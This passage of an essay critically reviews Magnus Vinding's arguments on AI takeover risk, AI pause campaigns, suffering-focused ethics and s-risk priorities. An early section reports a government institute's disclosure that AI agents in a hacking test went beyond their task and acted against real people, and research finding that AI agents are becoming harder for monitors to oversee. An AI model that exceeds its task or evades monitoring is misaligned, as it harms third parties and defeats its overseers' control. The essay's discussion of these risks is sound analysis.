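Go is an unusually easy case because its rules define exactly what winning is, whereas no rulebook defines what a good assistant should do. But Vinding was right that developers would get more than one try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* says progress has been more incremental than some people feared, which lets researchers correct mistakes as they go. It quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that safeguards can evolve "incrementally with our models". Another researcher, Garriga-Alonso, finds alignment easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their failures, as long as no new model gives its maker a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky and others still fear that there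 won't be enough time.

In the same reply, Vinding wrote that people worried about AI safety tend to underestimate how much programmers already focus on making software do what they intend. He is probably right about the effort, but it has not made AI reliable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new models before their release. In August 2026 it disclosed that, during one of its tests of hacking skills, AI agents had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), this was one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened that access and began monitoring runs as they happened. In December, UK AISI's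 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stated that "Alignment is not solved".

People can learn from failures only if they notice them, and noticing them is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some of them faster than expected. According to UK AISI, the overseer is typically a second AI that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. None of this makes it more plausible that the spam filter would take over the planet, but it does show that AI can act against its operators' wishes without being superintelligent, even when the operators specialize in this problem.

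### A chain of eight probabilities

At the end of the reply, Vinding treats Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps. He calculates the probability of the whole scenario as P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B) and so on, where P(B|A) means the probability of B if A is true. Strictly, each step should be conditional on all the earlier ones. He guesses at Gloor's probabilities, gives his own, and adds two sets that fall between them.

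| Whose probabilities | The eight steps, highest first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gloor's, as Vinding imagines them | 0.99^2 × 0.98^2 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.93 | about 0.77 |
| Much closer to Gloor's | 0.75^8 | about 0.1 |
| In between | 0.5^8 | about 0.004 |
| Vinding's | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2^2 × 0.1^2 × 0.08 × 0.01 | about 0.00000004 |

Vinding calls the figures illustrative and "more or less random", although he thinks their range roughly reflects where he and Gloor stand. He argues from the middle rows that even someone who mostly agrees with Gloor should give the scenario only about a 10 percent chance, too little for it to dominate all others.

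Vinding doesn't say which claims the eight numbers stand for, so nobody can check them individually. Some of Gloor's claims also aren't necessary for his conclusion. Gloor thinks AI would deserve serious concern even if it were more than a century away, allows for a transition lasting ten or twenty years, and counts several interacting systems as AI. If only five of the eight steps are necessary, a probability of 0.5 for each gives a combined probability of 3 percent instead of 0.4 percent, and 0.75 for each gives 24 percent instead of 10 percent.

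Small errors also grow quickly in a chain like this. If each of Vinding's numbers were half what it should be, his result would be 256 times too low. Raising the probability of every step from 0.75 to 0.9 lifts the total from 10 to 43 percent. The errors probably won't cancel out, because someone who is too sceptical about one step is likely to be too sceptical about the others. To estimate a later step such as the sixth, Vinding also has to imagine that the first five have already happened, which would mean his expectations about AI had been wrong five times in a row.

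Elsewhere in the reply he writes that Gloor's reasoning doesn't justify putting the chance of an AI takeover above, say, one in a thousand. The chain gives a probability of about one in 26 million. The two figures are compatible, since the first is only an upper limit and the chain may include more than a takeover. But they are so far apart that the lower one deserves little weight.

Even a 10 percent or 0.4 percent chance might be enough to put AI first, since people insure their houses against smaller risks. Vinding accepts that Gloor's scenario may deserve "significant priority" alongside others, but he argues that other scenarios have stakes just as high. Suppose that human-led space settlement has a 50 percent chance of causing the same amount of suffering. Someone who gives Gloor's scenario 10 percent should then work on AI only if the same effort would remove a more than five times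 larger share of the AI risk than of the settlement risk. At 0.4 percent, the share would have to be more than 125 times as large. So putting AI first could easily be right at 10 percent, but it is much harder to justify at 0.4 percent. But the 50 percent scenario also requires several steps, since humanity would have to survive, reach other stars and create beings that suffer there.

### Obedient machines and the people they obey

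Vinding answers that humans could also fill space with suffering in each of the ways Gloor describes for AI. He imagines the United States and China extending their race for growth beyond Earth. The people who spread furthest would tend to be those keenest on spreading, so evolution would favour expansion whether or not any AI had gone rogue. He thinks humans are considerably more likely than a rogue AI to drive space settlement, and in either case he expects spaceships to end up about as fast as physics allows.

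It is hard to see why human settlers would necessarily cause less suffering, so Vinding seems right that the stakes alone don't favour Gloor's position. But people who settle other star systems would presumably send machines ahead of them, which would have to act for years without instructions from home, so alignment would matter there too.

Researchers often think of alignment as mapping a set of human preferences onto a machine's goals. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that these preferences are too contradictory and incomplete to map with any precision. Some people think that ideally no sentient beings would exist in the future, while many classical utilitarians want a very large number, and no machine can aim for both. Even one person's preferences are incomplete, because a brain holds far too little information to settle every moral dilemma in the world today, let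 alone future ones. Nobody could examine your brain and work out what you will want for dinner in twenty years, from ingredients that don't exist yet. Vinding concludes that the most anyone can do is give machines rough rules that reflect a compromise between people who strongly disagree, which he still thinks is worth doing.

This is a convincing argument against a machine that would carry out humanity's will forever. Most alignment work has the more modest aim of getting AI to do what its designers or users intend. An assistant doesn't need to know what you will want for dinner in twenty years if it can ask you then. Even vague preferences rule out many outcomes. Gloor mentions an AI that is supposed to make people smile and does so by paralysing their facial muscles. People can agree that this is wrong without agreeing about population ethics.

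Animals fare worse under the modest aim, because the designers and users are all human. Vinding sees a much greater risk that AI will serve only humans and share their speciesism than that it will be indifferent to humans. A perfectly obedient system working for a chicken company would probably find ways to fit more birds into each shed. *Intense (and perhaps even moderate) human suffering eradicated*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a more hopeful view. The commenter isn't sure how politics would get us there, but thinks people free from intense suffering and from inequality of power would more likely than not want to help animals and be able to. However, people in rich countries already suffer less from hunger and disease than their ancestors did, and they eat a great deal of factory-farmed meat.

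### The AI pause

Campaigners for an AI pause want to give safety research time to catch up, so that humans can stay in control. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, published on 6 June 2024, Vinding objects that they treat human control as good and loss of control as bad. For someone trying to prevent s-risks, it isn't clear which is worse. He cites as an example Tomasik's 52 percent estimate, which barely favours human control.

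Tomasik's figure is so close because there are arguments on both sides. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he warns that a rogue AI would not necessarily care about the suffering of less powerful creatures. But humans might deliberately create far more minds. Gloor notes that some people want to settle space so that more happy beings can exist, and that total suffering could be very high if something went wrong for even a small share of them. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might create hardly any minds. The difference in suffering could still be enormous in either direction, so the close figure doesn't mean that the choice matters little.

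Vinding is "by no means opposed" to campaigning for a pause and thinks reasonable people can support one, but he doubts such campaigning is among the best ways to reduce suffering. He has more hope for work on preventing the very worst AI outcomes and for persuading more people to care about s-risks. He suspects that most realistic pauses would not be clearly beneficial on almost any impartial view, and he thinks most advocates are overconfident.

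People who put AI safety first see the risk as exceptional. *We're Not Ready*, whose author discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, assumes by default that technological progress is good but treats AI as a big exception that could transform the world soon. Those who give less weight to suffering than Vinding does also have a simpler reason to want human control, since losing it could kill everyone alive. A pause in AI development might help even on Vinding's terms. Changing how people think about animals takes decades, so anyone who hopes to do it before powerful AI arrives should welcome a delay, as long as values are likely to improve in the meantime.

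### Other ways to influence AI

Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, argues that one can expect AI to shape the future and still not make technical AI safety the priority. Such a future could be run by software, by computer copies of human brains, or by people who gradually upgrade themselves until they are mostly artificial. The AI systems might share power, as in a democracy, or one of them might have nearly all of it. The change might also take centuries, and altruists may have a better chance of success if it does.

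Some people would focus on a single dominant system even if they think one is unlikely to emerge, because influencing it would matter so much. Vinding answers that they would have to guess which system will win, whereas laws, institutions and shared values affect many systems at once, whichever ones win. He also suggests building up money and a movement that people can use later, when they know more. He does not dismiss technical safety work, but believes these broader strategies are among the most promising.

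One reply draws on Gloor's idea of a lever. If AI fixes the values of the future within a few decades, slow cultural work and money saved for later may both come too late. Guessing the winner has also become easier, since only a few companies build the strongest models, and an altruist could try to influence all of them. Sotala and Gloor (2017) add that a superintelligence could prevent some suffering risks as well as cause others. Work on AI might therefore be valuable even if Vinding is right that humans are the greater danger.

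In practice, Gloor and Vinding agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Gloor thinks spreading certain values could be especially useful among people likely to control the goals of advanced AI, and Vinding agrees with nearly all of Gloor's practical proposals. He thinks concern for suffering becomes even more important once one also considers a future run by humans. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether to persuade the public or a few thousand people in the AI industry.

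In *Cosmic AI safety*, Vinding (2024) asks how AI from Earth might affect civilisations elsewhere. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old and may go on producing life for hundreds of billions more, so humans may have arrived early. Much of our effect on the future could depend on whether our descendants, or their machines, fight or cooperate with civilisations that arise later. A powerful civilisation might even be here already and keeping quiet. Vinding wants researchers to consider such encounters when they design AI, though he admits that part of him reacts badly to such a speculative topic.

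He defends this by saying that we might influence other civilisations in several ways, and that at least one of them seems reasonably likely to be real. That is fair reasoning, but he treated Gloor's argument differently, as a series of necessary steps. At 5 percent each, four independent possibilities give a 19 percent chance that at least one is real, while four necessary steps give a chance of about six in a million. AI could also go badly in more than one way, for instance through a sudden takeover or through cruel people using obedient machines, and these chances add up too.

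Vinding appears to have published no essay on AI since then. In June 2026, the newest essay filed under AI on his blog was still the one about a pause. His list of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum includes only one about AI between January 2025 and May 2026, in which he asked whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was already better than OpenAI's o3 at the same running cost. He doesn't seem to have said whether the AI progress and incidents of 2026 have changed the probabilities he gave in 2018.

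## Suffering-focused ethics and its practical consequences, from 2020

Much of Vinding's advice about AI assumes that preventing extreme suffering should come before almost everything else. He defends that assumption at length in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020). He makes a modest claim, that reducing suffering should be a foremost priority in practice, and a bold one, that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. People with different moral theories can accept the modest claim, and most of his arguments support it much better than they support the bold one.

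### Why suffering might count for more than happiness

Vinding uses "suffering" to mean a state of mind that feels bad overall. A runner who is enjoying a race despite aching legs isn't suffering in this sense.

Many people treat suffering and happiness differently in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about which lives it is good to create. We seem to have a strong reason not to create a miserable child, but no comparable duty to create a happy one. Vinding borrows a thought experiment from Gloor and Adriano Mannino in which you can fly either to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or to a planet where you can rescue a thousand miserable ones. Many people would rescue the thousand. Loyalty to those who already exist doesn't seem to fully explain this asymmetry, because most people would probably also think it worse to add a million miserable lives to the world than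 to let a thousand happy people become miserable. So merely possible people seem to count when they would suffer.

Vinding also argues that suffering can be far more intense than happiness. Suppose someone offers you ten years of the greatest possible bliss in exchange for some period of the worst possible suffering. Many people would refuse, and Vinding thinks one full day of such suffering is about the most anyone would accept, which is a ratio of 3,650 days of bliss to one day of suffering.

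This is a good argument for the modest claim, and a classical utilitarian could accept it. It doesn't support the bold claim, because anyone who takes the offer accepts that enough happiness can outweigh agony. Vinding imagines a future population of 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999 percent are extremely happy and the rest live in extreme suffering. There are about 100 million happy people for each victim, so someone who asks for 3,650 to one should gladly accept this future, even though it contains 10^24 lives of agony. To reject it, Vinding needs the claim that happiness can't outweigh such suffering at any ratio.

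Evolution might explain why we dread suffering so much. A serious injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while a missed opportunity to mate usually doesn't, so natural selection may have made us weigh bad things too heavily. In his 2022 *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding asks why anyone should believe in a moral balance between happiness and suffering to begin with. He finds it plausible that no experience is better than being wholly undisturbed. He is right that explaining our dread of suffering does not show that happiness can balance it. But the explanation weakens any argument that relies on how people feel about trade-offs, including the one about ten years of bliss.

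### Can happiness outweigh the worst suffering?

Vinding's bold claim rests on what he calls the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. It gives the highest priority to suffering that the sufferers find unbearable, so that they couldn't consent to it however hard they tried, and that they judge nothing good could outweigh. For animals, which can't make such judgements, he applies the principle to suffering that feels about as intense.

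Vinding's most persuasive example is Dax Cowart, an American pilot. In 1973 a gas explosion killed Cowart's father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. Doctors treated him for 14 months while he was in agony and asked them to let him die. He later earned a law degree, married and described himself as happy. He still wished the doctors had let him die, and said no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through. Vinding asks who could be entitled to tell Cowart that he was wrong.

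Cases where people change their minds are harder. Some patients who beg for death are presumably glad later that nobody listened, but Vinding's principle favours the judgement they made in agony. He can reply that people who feel well forget how bad suffering is. He writes that it always unpleasantly surprises him, though he works on the subject. But agony can distort judgement too. Vinding also considers someone so ecstatic that they judge their joy to outweigh any suffering. He doubts that such states exist, and says that if that judgement conflicts with the judgement of someone in agony, we should side with whoever is worst off. That choice is humane, but someone who doesn't already give priority to the worst off has little reason to make it.

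A different objection proceeds by small steps. A day of torture seems less bad than a hundred days of something slightly milder. Those hundred days seem less bad than ten thousand days of something milder still. After enough steps, the day of torture is less bad than some vast number of days with a mild headache. If happiness can outweigh the headaches, it can also outweigh the torture.

Vinding denies that happiness can always outweigh even mild suffering, at least when one person gets the happiness and another the pain. He also offers several ways to stop the slide from torture to headaches:

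- There may be a sharp break at the point where a person can no longer consent. Vinding accepts the strange result that a split second of suffering beyond this point is worse than any length of suffering just short of it.
- The boundary may be vague, as it is between bald and not bald. Nobody can say which hair makes the difference, yet some people are clearly bald.
- Mild pains may add up to less and less. If each further headache added half as much badness as the one before, all the headaches in the universe would be less than twice as bad as the first.

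The last of these has the serious drawback that the millionth person's headache would count for practically nothing, although it hurts as much as the first person's. That conflicts with an assumption behind the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essay contest* on space expansion, that suffering matters equally regardless of who experiences it. The vague boundary seems the most defensible of the three. The choice hardly matters in everyday decisions, since long periods of intense suffering usually become unbearable at some point. Knutsson and Vinding (2024) likewise say in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort.

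### The empty world

Vinding's case against aiming for extinction had been practical, so it didn't settle whether it would be right to push a button that painlessly ended all life. In 2020 he answered that it would be, if the only alternative were a world that continued to contain extreme suffering. He doesn't think this is obviously absurd, because many of us would hesitate to push a button that created a world with such suffering.

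Vinding then argues that nobody should actually try to destroy the world. An attempt would probably fail and leave behind a less stable world, with less cooperation and less concern for suffering. He also thinks there is much more to gain from making a terrible future less likely than from preventing a decent one. People tend to prefer helping ten out of twenty to helping ten out of a hundred, though the number helped is the same, and Vinding thinks this bias makes abolishing all suffering look more valuable than it is. He suggests that even those who care only about suffering should adopt a flat rule against such attempts.

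Many suffering-focused philosophers go further and say that destroying the world would be wrong in itself. Jamie Mayerfeld, for example, holds that no amount of bliss can justify the lifelong torture of one being, but he also thinks it would be wrong to seek a painless end to sentient life. This answers the objection completely but weakens the bold claim, because if a ban on killing can take precedence over preventing extreme suffering, then preventing it isn't always what matters most.

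Vinding adds that classical utilitarianism has the same kind of problem, since in theory it could require us to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism to whom Vinding replied in 2022, grants that many of the common objections to it have similar counterparts against classical utilitarianism. This is a fair answer to a classical utilitarian, but it does nothing to persuade someone who thinks both theories are wrong.

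Chappell objects that utopia is clearly better than an empty void and that any acceptable moral theory must imply this. Most suffering-focused views are consistent with that claim, provided that the utopia contains no suffering. Some are not, and in their defence Vinding quotes the Danish poet Piet Hein, who wrote that the universe "wouldn't be missed if it didn't exist." A utopia with a few victims, like Omelas, is a harder case. Vinding would prefer the void, and I suspect most people's preference would depend on the number of victims.

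### The dispute with MacAskill

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the value of an outcome is the total well-being in it, so adding happy lives makes the world better. He reasoned that if creating a life of suffering is bad, creating a flourishing one must be good, because any argument for the first claim would also support the second. Vinding published a critique of the chapter containing this argument, "Is It Good to Make Happy People?", on 23 August 2022, and it drew 117 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

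Vinding replied that some arguments support only the first claim. He argued that suffering is bad and worth preventing, whereas the absence of pleasure is not a problem if nobody exists to miss it. A commenter objected that this restated the view MacAskill was attacking, since MacAskill could still ask why we should prevent what is bad but not bring about what is good. Vinding admitted that he had left much of the argument to the essays he linked to. He suggested that ethics is about solving problems, but acknowledged that not everyone shares this intuition.

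Vinding is right that MacAskill claimed too much. If morality is about answering complaints, for example, we have a reason not to create a miserable person, who could complain, but no reason to create a happy one, because someone who is never created can't complain. The commenter is also right that this won't persuade anyone who thinks morality includes creating good things.

Vinding's better criticism is that the chapter does not address whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. One can agree with MacAskill that happy lives are worth creating and still refuse to create a billion of them if doing so also meant creating one life of torture. A large future will almost certainly contain some extreme suffering, so this question matters more in practice than the one in the chapter's title.

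### What most people think

In December 2022 Vinding argued that popular views of population ethics also imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes. He drew on a study in which Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people to judge populations of happy and unhappy individuals. On average, people gave misery somewhat more weight than happiness, even when the researchers described the two as equally intense. Vinding combined this with what he called asymmetric scope sensitivity, the idea that misery gains weight faster than happiness as populations grow. If the future may contain enormous numbers of beings, preventing enormous numbers of miserable ones becomes a priority.

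The argument depends mostly on the premise about growing numbers. If misery always counted one and a half times as much as happiness, any population in which more than 60 percent were happy would be good overall, whether it contained a hundred people or 10^32. Very large futures become a special worry only if the required percentage of happy people rises with the size of the population. But nobody can picture 10^32 people, so people's answers about huge populations may be a poor guide to what they would think on reflection.

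A Future of Life Institute survey with more than 14,000 respondents offers Vinding some further support. The most popular aim for a future civilisation was minimizing suffering, well ahead of maximizing positive experiences. That fits the modest claim, but it doesn't show that the respondents would give up any amount of happiness to prevent one case of agony.

### The case for working on s-risks

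The case for giving priority to s-risks depends on how much suffering there could be, how likely it is and how few people are trying to prevent it. For the scale, Vinding cites Bostrom's estimate that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^60 if computers can host minds. His argument needs only the lower figure, so it doesn't depend on digital sentience, which he doubts.

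On probability, Vinding cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that settling space would probably lead to continual war. But no one has a good estimate, and Vinding's argument against Gloor, which relied on a long chain of probabilities, could also be made against any detailed s-risk scenario. His best answer is that there are many routes to a terrible future. Vinding also disputes Gloor's argument, based on a comparison with wars, for concentrating on a few rare scenarios, since a very bad outcome needn't be rare.

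Neglect is the easiest part to establish. In late 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering had the equivalent of about three full-time staff.

In an essay on Pearce's plan to abolish suffering through biotechnology, Vinding compares setting priorities to collecting taxes. To raise the most revenue, a government should concentrate on the rich, who have most of the money. Similarly, to prevent the most suffering, people should concentrate on the worst futures. Completing Pearce's plan a century sooner would mostly improve futures that were already going fairly well. One might object that eradicating suffering on Earth is the surest way to keep it from spreading into space, as it was with smallpox. Vinding replies that smallpox was a much simpler problem, because suffering, unlike smallpox, evolved to serve a function in animals.

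The tax comparison leaves out how hard the money is to collect. Rich people can hire good accountants, so a tax office might raise more from people whose income it can see. Similarly, the worst futures may contain most of the suffering but be the ones altruists can do least about.

### The Center and the politics

Vinding and Tobias Baumann, a former Jane Street trader, founded the Center for Reducing Suffering to build up research on how to reduce suffering, which hardly existed as a field. The Center (2025) describes its aim as preventing the worst forms of suffering, now and in the long-term future, for all sentient beings. It has mainly produced free books and essays. Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) introduces s-risks, and *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* collects many of Vinding's replies to critics. The Center has also run a fellowship and an introductory course.

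Vinding thinks very bad outcomes are most likely to come from bad politics. He proposes in *Reasoned Politics* (2022) that people first settle what politics should aim at and then look for the policies that the evidence favours. For example, two people might agree about how a ban on hen cages would affect the hens and the price of eggs, but still disagree about the ban because only one of them thinks hens matter, and arguing about egg prices wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

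Vinding starts from the suffering of all sentient beings, so ending the cruel treatment of animals is a very high priority for him. He also defends individual liberty, partly because people need to talk freely and live together peacefully to reduce suffering. But starting with values may not help a campaigner who wants to win a vote to ban cages. People who disagree about the value of a hen can agree on a ban because crowded sheds spread disease, and insisting on discussing values first could lose the majority for the ban.

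### Cluelessness and the turn to virtue

In the introduction to the 2020 book, Vinding suggested that a well-spent hundred dollars might prevent one part in 10^24 of the extreme suffering in a vast future population, which could mean sparing someone a whole lifetime of it. But a hundred dollars might also add that much suffering. A campaign for hens, for example, could make people kinder to all animals or provoke a backlash that lasts for generations. Long-term cluelessness means not knowing whether an action's total effects over the far future are good or bad. If the unknown effects were equally likely to be good or bad, they would cancel out, and we could judge the action by its foreseeable effects. Those who take cluelessness seriously think we aren't entitled to assume the odds are equal.

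*Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as director of the center, another group that works on s-risks, because he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether such work reduces or increases suffering. It adds that for six years he had regarded s-risk reduction as the most important thing in the world, and that he wasn't confident his new plans avoided the problem of cluelessness either.

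Vinding wrote two essays on the subject in 2025, *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* in June and *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* in August. A virtue-based approach is concerned with the character people show and develop, such as their compassion and honesty, as well as the consequences of their actions.

Whether this helps depends on why compassion is supposed to matter. If it matters because compassionate people cause less suffering in the long run, the problem remains, since nobody who is clueless about the long run can know that they do. If compassion is simply the right response to suffering, there is a reason to help someone in agony whatever happens in a thousand years. This avoids the problem, but it no longer gives us a way to identify which action will leave the least suffering in the world. It also weakens the argument for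 prioritizing s-risks, which depended on adding up consequences across the whole future. A compassionate person will care about distant victims as well as near ones, but won't know from compassion alone how to help them.

Motives are hard to know too. Vinding wrote in 2020 that people probably deceive themselves about how much they want good outcomes and how much they want approval from their peers. Self-deception is also the subject of his *Narrative Self-Deception*. Someone who relies on compassion as a guide therefore has to tell it apart from the wish to look compassionate. Motives are still easier to learn about than the far future, because a person can ask honest friends about them.

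*Compassionate Purpose*, which Vinding published in May 2026, combines ethics with self-help. It covers self-compassion, motivation, habits and relationships as means to reducing extreme suffering. One reader reported that a draft chapter on healthy habits had persuaded him to keep a regular bedtime, which gave him two more waking hours a day. People can check the effects of such advice on themselves within a month, but the effects of what they do with the extra time remain as uncertain as before.

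The Center, which Vinding left in 2026, plans to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027 and wants to raise $100,000 by March to hire one or two researchers on AI or space. The researchers will have to judge which rules for AI and space would make astronomical suffering less likely. Clifton changed direction because he came to doubt that anyone can make that kind of judgement.
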